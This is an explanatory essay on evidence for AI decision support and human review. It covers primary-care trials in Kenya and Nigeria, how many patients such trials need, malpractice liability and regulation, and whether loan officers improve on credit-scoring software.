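Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of medical training. Its tool, AI Consult, works inside the electronic record. Whenever the clinician finishes filling in a field, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A green tick means the model found no problems, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert pops up, and the clinician has to acknowledge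 it before carrying on.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors checked a sample of the records for mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. But when staff telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

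Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. Treatment errors appeared to fall by 13% when doctors rated the records and by 22% when language models rated them, which is a reason to be wary of letting AI judge AI.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, and published it in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly gave the tool to 52 of the 103 clinical officers who treated them. They assigned the tool by clinician, not by patient, because clinicians who had learned from its advice would still use that knowledge when treating the next patient without it.

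The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or hospital care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family doctors decided which cases counted as failures without knowing who had used the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction of the difference probably changed because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers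 were 90 and 585. If patients do worse at some clinics than at others, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. With or without the adjustment, the trial did not show a benefit, and it made a large one unlikely, since the estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The written records did improve. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that the panel approved the recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds that it approved the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

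Better plans may have made so little visible difference partly because patients' outcomes had little room to improve. Most patients had infections or other short illnesses, and about 98% avoided treatment failure without the tool. Clinicians also didn't always follow good advice. The panel rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red-alert outputs as safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only about a fifth of these cases and partly in another 57%.

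Patients can also go untreated after a diagnosis. Among those newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 23 of 132 in the AI group and 36 of 153 in the other group started treatment. Even if more had started, two weeks would be far too short to see whether treatment had prevented strokes. Developers have released much stronger models since GPT-4o, which might give better advice, but a better model would not by itself get more of these patients onto treatment.

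Agweyu and colleagues also cite two other randomised trials published in 2026, by Tao and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. Both tested chatbots, one for moving patients from primary care to a specialist and the other for primary care.

### When reviewers see only the notes

Better records also may not mean better care. A reviewer reading the notes can check whether the plan fits the recorded symptoms, but can't tell whether the clinician failed to ask about something or recorded an answer wrongly. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria.

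Each of 660 patients first saw a community health worker, who wrote a plan, received comments on it from a language model and then wrote a revised plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined the patient, chose the treatment and later judged both plans without being told which was which. The researchers also arranged laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections. Nobody treated a patient according to the AI-assisted plans, so the study measures the quality of the plans, not patients' outcomes.

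The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the model's comments, and they said the model had helped them give better care in 95% of visits. But the doctors who had examined the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans. The error rate for the revised plans was only about one percentage point lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

Three academic doctors then reviewed the notes of 59 of these patients, whom the researchers had picked mainly because the first doctors had seen serious problems or large changes in their plans. The academics thought the model's comments had cut the share of plans with errors by about 16 percentage points. For the same 59 patients, the doctors who had examined them saw a drop of less than 4 points, which again could have been due to chance.

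The academics may still have been right. They had more training, and much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more active treatment. The academics may have given proper weight to a long-term danger, while the doctors on site may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to take the tablets.

The laboratory results are harder to dispute, and they showed little benefit. The model led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, but only one of each came back positive. It also led them to drop 31 malaria tests, 30 of which were negative. Treatment for the three conditions did not become significantly more accurate.

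The health workers were also only slightly better than chance at filtering out the model's poor advice. About 53% of all the changes it suggested would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's, compared with 58% of the changes they accepted.

The Nigerian results give reason to doubt that the 16% fall in diagnostic errors at Penda came entirely from better care, because Korom's reviewers also worked from the records. They also show that staff satisfaction is weak evidence of better care. In Penda's survey, every respondent who had the tool said it had improved their care. A hospital that wants a better test without running a large trial could have a second clinician examine a sample of patients and judge the plans afterwards.

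### How many patients a trial needs

The Penda tool might still have a benefit too small for the trial to detect. Even a small benefit would be worth having, because the model cost only about 4 US cents per patient. If the tool prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, as the adjusted estimate suggests, preventing each one costs about $8 in model fees.

The trouble is that small effects on uncommon events take enormous trials to confirm. If *p*₁ is the share of patients who do badly without the tool and *p*₂ the share with it, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

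*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor of 7.85 in the formula gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the groups, so a trial needs about four times as many patients to detect a difference half as large.

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The formula gives 2,316 patients per group. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each adds less information than an independent patient would, and the researchers multiplied the number by 1.5 to compensate. They also allowed for losing touch with 10% of patients. The total is about 7,700 patients, somewhat below the 9,000 they aimed for. The table applies the same method to smaller effects.

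| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 1.0% | 7,700 |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 1.6% | 58,000 |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 1.7% | 106,000 |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 1.8% | 244,000 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.4% | 0.3% | 182,000 |

Preventing 15% of treatment failures would be a respectable result for a tool this cheap, but confirming it would take more than 100,000 patients. The last row uses the rates in the trial itself, where 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group went into hospital or died. Two independent academics, hired by the trial's sponsor, ran simulations and also found that detecting a modest effect on these events would take more than 100,000 patients. Those involved decided not to extend the trial. The panel did not attribute any of the 31 cases to the tool, but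 the trial was too small to rule out a rare harm.

MASAI was far too small to confirm a 12% fall in interval cancers. The formula gives a required sample of about 1.2 million women, even without the allowances for clinicians and lost patients, which is more than ten times as many as took part.

Researchers can keep a trial affordable by enrolling patients who are more likely to do badly. If 20% of patients had a poor outcome instead of 2%, a trial could detect the same 15% reduction with about 8,800 people, fewer than Penda enrolled. Such a trial might follow patients with diabetes or heart failure for a year. Its result would apply only to similar patients, so a clinic would still not know whether the tool helped people with coughs and fevers.

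## Assigning responsibility when a doctor uses the system

Even a system that helps patients on average will harm some of them, and those patients may seek compensation. Broadly, the doctor is responsible for the medical decision, the hospital for choosing the system and supervising its use, and the maker for defects in it.

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. A doctor breaches that duty by failing to meet the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the same circumstances. A mistake is not automatically a breach, since careful radiologists also miss faint tumours. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain that the United States and Germany both use this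 framework but apply it differently. An American jury of laypeople chooses between experts hired by each side, while a German judge relies heavily on an independent, court-appointed expert.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | Usual claim |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist dismisses a correct alert after a glance | The doctor | Malpractice |
| A hospital copies another's alert threshold and never tests it | The hospital | Negligence in choosing or running equipment |
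| A programming error makes the software skip part of each scan | The maker | Product liability |

A single case can involve failures by the doctor, the hospital and the maker. Suppose a patient dies of sepsis after a score like the first version of Epic's gave no alert. The doctor may have taken the lack of an alert as reassurance, the hospital may never have tested the score on its own patients, and the maker may have measured its accuracy against billing codes.

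### What American regulators check

American law treats software for diagnosis as a medical device, which the FDA regulates, unless it meets all four conditions that Congress set in 2016. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), exempt software must:

1. not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or a continuous measurement such as a heart tracing;
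2. work from medical information such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines;
3. give recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement;
4. let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Every system that reads scans fails the first condition and is therefore a device, even if a radiologist could easily check its marks. Software that advises patients directly is also a device. So is software for urgent decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. A sepsis alert that calls for treatment within the hour would presumably be a device for that reason.

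The FDA relaxed how it applies the third condition in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a single answer instead of a list of options, or a risk score for a disease, was a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency now chooses not to enforce the rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, but still doesn't say such software meets the third. The agency made this change without asking for public comment and could reverse it later.

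In the FDA's examples, software needs no authorisation to predict a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does need authorisation to predict a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. A program may also suggest diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results, and may name just one if the alternatives are highly improbable. The National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

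A language model's diagnosis is harder to check than a mark on a scan, yet a model that gives doctors a diagnosis from the written record may reach a hospital without FDA review. Price wrote that the 2022 guidance assumed a professional with the time and training to evaluate recommendations, when a busy one might just pick the first on the list. He explained that the FDA objected to single recommendations because people tend to defer to them. The 2026 guidance weakens that protection, so more of the checking falls to the doctor and the hospital's own tests.

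### European device law and the AI Act

In the European Union, software that informs a diagnosis generally needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses medical devices before they are sold. EU law has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that lets a doctor review the basis for its recommendations.

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for makers of high-risk AI devices, covering data quality, risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that an AI device counts as high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment. Industry groups wanted device law alone to cover these products, but the EU's legislators refused. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that in July 2026 the legislators did postpone the duties for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. A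 device already on the market by then is generally exempt until its maker changes the design significantly.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the Act's oversight duty. It requires makers to supply a system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, notice faults and "remain aware" of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard the output or stop the system. A separate article requires the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

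These duties would give a doctor grounds to complain about a screen that hides how to reject an output. But Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no required rate of catching errors, so a hospital could comply with the wording and still give its radiologists too many scans. The duty to support overseers might cover workload, but only if regulators or courts read it that way. Making doctors aware of automation bias is also a weak remedy, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still reasoned worse after bad advice.

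Even the 2028 date may not settle which rules apply. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent.

### Discrimination rules and medical boards

A 2024 US federal rule forbids hospitals, clinics and doctors who receive federal health funding from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts as well as AI. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

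The duty to look for problems depends on which inputs the software uses. It clearly covers a kidney calculator that adjusts for race. Software that analyzes only photographs of skin may use none of the listed inputs and still miss more melanomas on dark skin. The general ban on discrimination covers that software too, but the hospital will probably discover the problem only if it compares results between groups, as a good local test does.

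State medical boards license doctors and can discipline them even when no patient sues. Their national federation said in 2024 that a doctor who uses AI remains responsible for the care and should be able to justify either following or rejecting its advice. Boards have little power over software companies, and Utah's board could not get Doctronic's prescription renewals suspended.

### Four ways one scan can turn out

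Suppose a patient arrives with a sudden, severe headache. Software checks a CT scan of the head for bleeding, and a radiologist decides what to report.

If the software correctly flags a bleed and the radiologist agrees, treatment can start. The patient may still die, but the family would struggle to show that the radiologist breached the standard of care.

If the software correctly flags a bleed and the radiologist rejects the alert, the patient may suffer brain damage and sue. The rejection was not negligent if a reasonably careful radiologist could have looked at that scan, with that alert, and seen no bleed. But the hospital's records show that a warning arrived in time, which helps the patient's lawyer. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on an older form of this problem. He wrote that once somebody points out an abnormality clearly enough for jurors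 to see it, it is hard to convince them to excuse the specialist who missed it. A stored AI mark can have the same effect on jurors.

If the software misses the bleed and the radiologist agrees with it, the radiologist can't defend the report just by saying that the software found nothing, because their duty was to read the scan. They can argue that careful colleagues would have missed the bleed too, and the software's miss might support that. If a false alarm leads to harmful treatment, the question is again whether a careful doctor would have accepted the alarm. Unusual advice is riskier to follow than standard advice, because the patient's expert witness can say that nobody normally treats patients that way.

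If the software is wrong and the radiologist rejects its output, the patient gets the right care and nobody sues. Courts therefore rarely see the overrides that helped patients. A radiologist may be sued for wrongly dismissing one alert after correctly dismissing hundreds of false ones. An override log could show the jury some of those correct dismissals.

### What mock jurors decided

Very few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a verdict, so the best evidence on how jurors might react comes from experiments. In 2019 Price and two other legal scholars argued that malpractice law favours standard care and so could discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this argument in March 2020 on a representative sample of 2,000 American adults and published the results in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021).

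Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system about chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating means less risk of liability. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American and German adults and with German doctors. They included the doctors because doctors serve as the experts in German courts.

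| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI advised | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | High | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High | High | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The 2026 paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

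In 2020, doctors who agreed with the AI were rated 1.22 points higher than doctors who gave the same dose against its advice, whichever dose it was. Giving the standard dose instead of the high one raised the rating by 0.68. By 2023 the American figures had fallen to 0.42 and 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their result as a replication, and the pattern did hold, but the benefit of agreeing with the AI was only about a third as large. The two studies recruited through different companies and worded the question slightly differently, so the drop doesn't prove that people had become less impressed by AI.

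Contrary to the 2019 prediction, rejecting unusual AI advice did not make doctors look safer. In 2020 Americans slightly preferred accepting the high-dose advice, and in 2023 they rated accepting and rejecting it about equally. But the study covers one choice of treatment, and the doctor's reasons for rejecting the advice might matter more in a real trial.

Two further experiments, led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, are closer to diagnostic work. The first asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for a missed brain bleed:

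| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | One-third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly three-quarters |

The radiologist therefore lost the support of almost a fifth of the participants when the AI had found the bleed, and gained little support when the AI had missed it too. 2 Minute Medicine reports that participants were equally likely to side with the radiologist whether the AI had also missed the abnormality or no AI was used, so the gap between 56% and 50% may be due to chance.

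Learning what share of the system's all-clears are wrong made people more sympathetic to the radiologist, and so did learning what share of its flags are wrong. A jury needs the second figure to judge a dismissed flag. In the screening example at the start, about three in four flags were false, so a radiologist who never dismissed one would recall many healthy women. Jurors can't take that into account if they hear only about the one flag that was correct.

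The second experiment, from March 2026, varied when the radiologist read the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people read about a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had missed. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI's alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the alert. If the two groups were about the same size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

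The radiologist in the second version looked more careful despite being wrong twice. That gives hospitals a legal reason, as well as medical ones, to have the doctor read first. But AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a double reading would reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

These percentages don't predict verdicts, because participants read short descriptions without the competing experts or arguments of a real trial. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, although Tobia and colleagues point out that the likely verdict influences the settlement. The comparisons between versions are more reliable than the percentages.

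### Whether the doctor should carry the blame

One argument for holding the doctor responsible is that the doctor can examine the patient, order another test or refuse to act on the output. Doctors also have a licence to lose, insurance that can pay an injured patient and a duty to that patient. If they weren't responsible for mistakes, they would have less reason to look at the scan properly when tired. Holding the doctor responsible also helps the patient, who can sue without having to work out why a neural network gave the wrong score.

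This argument assumes the doctor can catch the error. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who lack the time and information to bear it. They add that many hospital risk scores and general-purpose language models are unregulated, so the doctor may be the first person outside the company or hospital to question the output. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone", because the human takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

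The experiments on review support the objection, since doctors often follow wrong outputs. The threat of a lawsuit may make a doctor try harder, but it doesn't provide more time when the hospital allows one minute for a case that needs four, or supply facts that are missing from the file.

Fear of liability can also make doctors accept the software's flags when they would otherwise dismiss them. Grayson Baird, who worked on both of Bernstein's experiments, says that radiologists are penalized too heavily for disagreeing with AI, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result. In the screening example, the software flags 149 healthy women. Suppose a radiologist would normally dismiss 100 of those flags, but dismisses only 50 for fear of a lawsuit. Fifty more healthy women go for tests, and the hospital's records show the radiologist agreeing with the software more often.

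The argument for holding the doctor responsible is strong when the doctor has met the patient, or has read the scan before seeing the system's output and had time to think. It is much weaker when the doctor signs sixty plans an hour that the system drafted. A fair test would be whether a careful doctor, with the time and information the hospital provided, would have caught the error. If not, making the doctor pay compensates the patient but does little to prevent further injuries.

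### Moving liability to hospitals and makers

One proposal, which legal scholars call enterprise liability, would make the hospital liable for all harm from the AI it uses, including mistakes by doctors who are not its employees. This matches responsibility to control fairly well, because the hospital picks the software, sets the threshold and decides how many cases each doctor reviews. It would also give the hospital a reason to test the software locally. The main drawback is that small hospitals might stop using helpful tools because they can't afford the tests or the insurance. Doctors would still have some reason to be careful, because they would still answer to their medical boards.

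Another proposal is to hold the maker liable. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on Britain and Ireland, found courts reluctant to hold developers liable and more inclined to hold responsible whoever made the final decision. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* explains that under European law a radiologist is liable only if at fault, while liability for defective medical equipment doesn't require fault.

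A new EU directive strengthens claims against makers of products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and lets them presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

American patients face more obstacles. Makers can often argue that they had a duty to warn the doctor, not the patient. Federal law also blocks many state-law claims over devices that went through the FDA's most demanding approval process, but most AI products went through an easier process that gives makers less protection.

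Proving a defect would be difficult under either system. Software with a sensitivity of 90% misses one in ten patients who have the disease, even when it works as the maker promised. So a patient would have to show more than a missed diagnosis, for example that the software did worse than its label stated or that the maker knew it failed on a certain scanner.

The case for holding makers liable is clearest for autonomous systems, because no doctor reviews the output. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of such systems should accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses and carry insurance for them. If someone forces doctors to use an AI system in a way that stops them from reducing the risk, the association wants that party to be liable. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the retinal system formerly called IDx-DR, has said it accepts responsibility for the system's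 diagnoses when clinics use it as intended. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers its prescribing AI.

A company can price that risk more easily for retinal photographs than for general diagnosis. The retinal system looks for one disease, and an insurer can use its trial to estimate how often it will miss that disease. A general language model can make many kinds of mistake, some of which its maker has never measured. A company that pays for missed disease but not for unnecessary referrals also has a reason to set its software to refer too many patients. A hospital that accepts the company's offer therefore still has to check how many healthy people the system sends to its specialists.

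## Testing whether human review improves lending and investment decisions

A bank could copy the hospital's arrangement by having software assess each loan or investment and leaving the decision to a loan officer or adviser. Whether that person improves on the software depends on the same four things that make a doctor's review useful: information the system lacks, enough time to use it, feedback on mistakes, and loyalty to the person the decision affects.

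| | Doctor reviewing a diagnosis | Officer reviewing a loan | Adviser reviewing an investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information the system lacks | Plenty, if the doctor has met the patient | Plenty for a small firm with few records, little if the officer has only the software's file | The customer's plans, debts and nerves |
| Time | From seconds for a scan to a full consultation | From a glance to a half-hour interview | Usually a meeting |
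| Feedback | A biopsy or follow-up settles many cases | Months or years later, and only for loans that the bank made | Years later, and hard to separate from luck |
| Loyalty | To the patient | To the lender | To the customer in principle, though the bank may reward sales |

The easiest difference to overlook is that a loan officer works for the lender, whereas a doctor and a patient normally want the same result. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) defines a good credit decision for a lender as one that is at least profitable, has low default rates and complies with the law, though further standards, such as non-discrimination, may apply. Under the basic definition, an expensive loan can count as a good decision even if the borrower has to sell the family car to repay it.

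Investment results are a poor measure of an adviser's skill because luck affects them so much. Suppose a good adviser's recommendations earn one percentage point a year more than a poor adviser's, and luck moves the gap by about ten points in a typical year. It would take nearly 400 years of results for the difference to be statistically significant. A bank can judge the advice itself much sooner, by checking whether the adviser ignored a customer's debts or recommended a fund with high fees.

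### What happens to people the bank turns down

When a bank rejects a loan applicant, it never learns whether that person would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

Hospitals have a similar problem because doctors decide who gets a biopsy, as in the British study of prostate software. But a tumour that doctors miss may be found later, whereas a bank that refuses a loan can't learn by waiting whether it would have been repaid.

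Credit records may show that a rejected applicant borrowed elsewhere and repaid. This is useful evidence, but the other loan probably had a different size and interest rate, and both can affect whether someone repays. Cancer diagnosis is different, because whether a man has cancer today doesn't depend on whether he gets a biopsy.

The missing outcomes also affect the software, because it learns from past loans. It is often trained on the public records of LendingClub, an American company that arranged loans between individuals. *FedIncome* (2026) describes these records as covering more than $50 billion of loans from 2007 to 2018, with repayment outcomes for the applications that received funding. Suppose a lender's officers used to approve people with missed payments only if they had a convincing explanation, such as a long illness. In the lender's records, borrowers with missed payments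 would have repaid well. Software trained on those records would give missed payments little weight and would approve applicants without such an explanation.

### Which overrides the bank can learn from

Take an invented bank whose typical loan earns 600 if the borrower repays and loses 6,000 if the borrower defaults. If the chance of default is *p*, the expected profit is:

600 × (1 − *p*) − 6,000 × *p* = 600 − 6,600*p*

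This is zero when *p* is 600 ÷ 6,600, or about 9.1%. The bank should lend to applicants below that risk and reject those above it.

A default costs ten times as much as a repaid loan earns, so the override formula gives the same thresholds as for a disease that is ten times as harmful to miss as to suspect wrongly. An officer who approves applicants against the software's advice has to be right about more than 91% of them. An officer who rejects applicants against its advice needs to be right about only a little more than 9%. The bank can check the approvals but not the rejections:

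| | Officer approves | Officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends approval | Bank sees whether the borrower repays | No outcome |
| Software recommends rejection | Bank sees whether the override was right | No outcome |

Suppose officers approve 200 applicants whom the software had marked for rejection. The bank makes 27,600 on these loans if 14 default and loses 38,400 if 24 default, and its records will show which happened. Now suppose officers reject 200 applicants whom the software had marked for approval. Rejecting them costs the bank 54,000 in lost profit if 5% would have defaulted and saves it 78,000 if 15% would have, but the bank's records are the same in both cases because it never made the loans.

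Loan officers will probably try to avoid the mistakes their managers can see. Managers can see defaults but not lost customers, so an officer without a sales target has a reason to reject too many applicants. Doctors have the opposite incentive, because fear of lawsuits encourages them to flag too many patients.

A bank can estimate the missing outcomes by lending to a random sample of the people whom officers reject. With 100 such loans, a true default rate of 5% would usually produce between one and nine defaults, and a rate of 15% between eight and 22, so the bank could usually tell the two apart. If the rate were 15%, the test would cost 39,000. A hospital can get similar information more cheaply by having a second doctor reread a sample of cleared scans.

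A bank that assigns applications to officers at random can also compare strict officers with lenient ones. Suppose a strict officer approves 800 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 32 (4%) default, and a lenient one approves 900 of another 1,000, of whom 45 (5%) default. Both default rates are well below the break-even rate of 9.1%. But the lenient officer made 100 extra loans and had 13 extra defaults, so about 13% of the extra loans defaulted, and together they lost the bank 25,800. This assumes the lenient officer would also have approved everyone the strict one did.

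### When the lender knows something the software doesn't

A randomised trial shows that human discretion can help, but only with some borrowers. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 companies that let business customers pay for goods later (trade credit). The firm Credit2B gave these companies a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer, based on a neural network that predicted late payment. From the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the companies also had an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower a customer's limit if they had private information.

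The other companies could still depart from the recommended limits, though their internal rules restricted this. The trial therefore compares two levels of discretion rather than human decisions with software decisions. The slider changed behaviour, since departures from the recommended limits grew 18% more in the slider group.

Over the following three months, the slider group's customers had better payment records and better credit scores than the control group's. The improvement in credit risk came only from private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. For private firms that were on social media, the extra discretion made no detectable difference. So even in 2018, software could replace much of what a supplier knew about its customers. The average company in the trial had more than 7,000 customers, too many for anyone to know well.

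Selective labels are less of a problem in this trial than in most lending studies, because a supplier that lowers a customer's credit limit still sees how the customer repays the remaining credit. Many customers also bought from several suppliers at once, so Costello and colleagues could compare how the same customer did with different suppliers in the same month. However, the trial was short, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

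Other evidence suggests that reviewers often add little to what is already in the file. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examines commercial loans where a scorecard gives each company a preliminary risk rating and a manager sets the final one. An algorithm predicted the manager's final rating with more than 95% accuracy. But the algorithm's inputs included assessments of how well each company was run, so human judgement was already part of the data. The accuracy figure also doesn't show how well the algorithm could predict whether a company would repay.

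Human reviewers may help predict defaults even when they have no private knowledge of the borrower. *Second Opinions*, a conference poster by Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026), used LendingClub data from 2007 to 2020. After an algorithm had assessed the applications, the company's staff verified some of them, including some picked at random. The researchers compared verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles. Verified borrowers paid higher interest rates, and the increases helped to predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's own rates.

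A higher rate can itself cause a default, because it makes the loan harder to repay. To test this, Woo and colleagues used a disruption to LendingClub's funding in 2016, which presumably moved rates for reasons unrelated to individual borrowers. They concluded that the reviewers had mostly spotted risk that the algorithm missed, though they may have raised some rates only out of caution.

They also say that the reviewers interpreted the same information differently. This is doubtful, because *FedIncome* explains that "verified" in LendingClub's records means documents such as pay stubs or tax returns supported the stated income. A reviewer who has seen a pay stub has more information than an algorithm that has only the applicant's word. If the company also picked people for verification because they looked risky in ways the data don't record, those people would have defaulted more often whatever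 the reviewers did.

### Officers with the final say at a Chinese lender

A small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, has tried all three arrangements. Loan officers made its lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and software made them alone from 2021. In mid-2023 the company brought officers back, after regulators had capped its interest rates at 24% and competition had pushed it towards new types of borrowers.

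Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the lender's current process in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. The software draws on more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the salesperson handling the application. The officer makes the final decision and writes down the reasons.

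The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The software had recommended rejecting 61% of them.

| Average per loan | Software's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The officers' decisions earned about 9% more profit per loan than the researchers estimate the software's recommendations would have earned. But the officers set credit limits 27% higher, so the company earned less per yuan of credit offered. The extra profit is still a gain if the company has money to spare, but it may not be if the company could have lent the extra money to someone else. Although the officers raised the average profit, they reduced the estimated profit on about 43% of the loans.

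The weak point is the estimate of the software's profit. Nobody observed that profit because the company followed the officers' decisions, so Chen and colleagues had to estimate it. They assumed that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the software's. Miao Liu of Boston College finds this the most troubling assumption, in discussion slides with the same title as the paper.

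Suppose the software recommends 50,000 yuan, the officer lends 100,000, and the borrower can't repay, so the company loses 20,000. The calculation assumes that the smaller loan would also have failed and lost 10,000, so the officer seems to have cost the company 10,000. But if the borrower would have repaid the smaller loan at a profit of 4,000, the officer cost the company 24,000. The method therefore understates the harm when the borrower would have repaid the smaller loan, which is when lending more does the most damage.

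Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis using only loans without a default, and most of their findings about when officers help or hurt held up. Those findings became weaker when the researchers assumed that customers would borrow the same amount under the software's limit, provided it was high enough.

The data also include only loans that officers approved, because Chinese privacy rules don't let the company keep information about rejected applicants. Chen and colleagues say that officers rarely reject an applicant whom the software has approved. Liu wants the company to count these rejections. He wouldn't worry much if they made up less than 5%, but would want stronger caveats if they made up 20–30%.

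Another reason not to generalise from this lender is that it nearly always gets its principal back, because China has no personal bankruptcy and the company pressures late payers by contacting their relatives and business associates. Approving a risky applicant therefore costs it much less than it would cost the invented bank, which loses 6,000 on every default. A bank in a country where borrowers can go bankrupt shouldn't expect its officers to make money by overruling so many rejections.

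### Sales targets and tired officers

The study gives stronger evidence about when officers help than about how much they help on average. The table shows the difference between the officers' estimated contribution to profit on certain loans and on other loans, in percentage points of the amount borrowed. The average contribution was only 0.21 points.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in contribution |
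|---|---|---|
| Officer notes that the borrower's family will help | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Officer writes a long comment | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| Borrower also has loans from other institutions | 38.3% | −1.47 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Officer is behind the usual number of approvals for the time of day | 41.1% | −0.70 |
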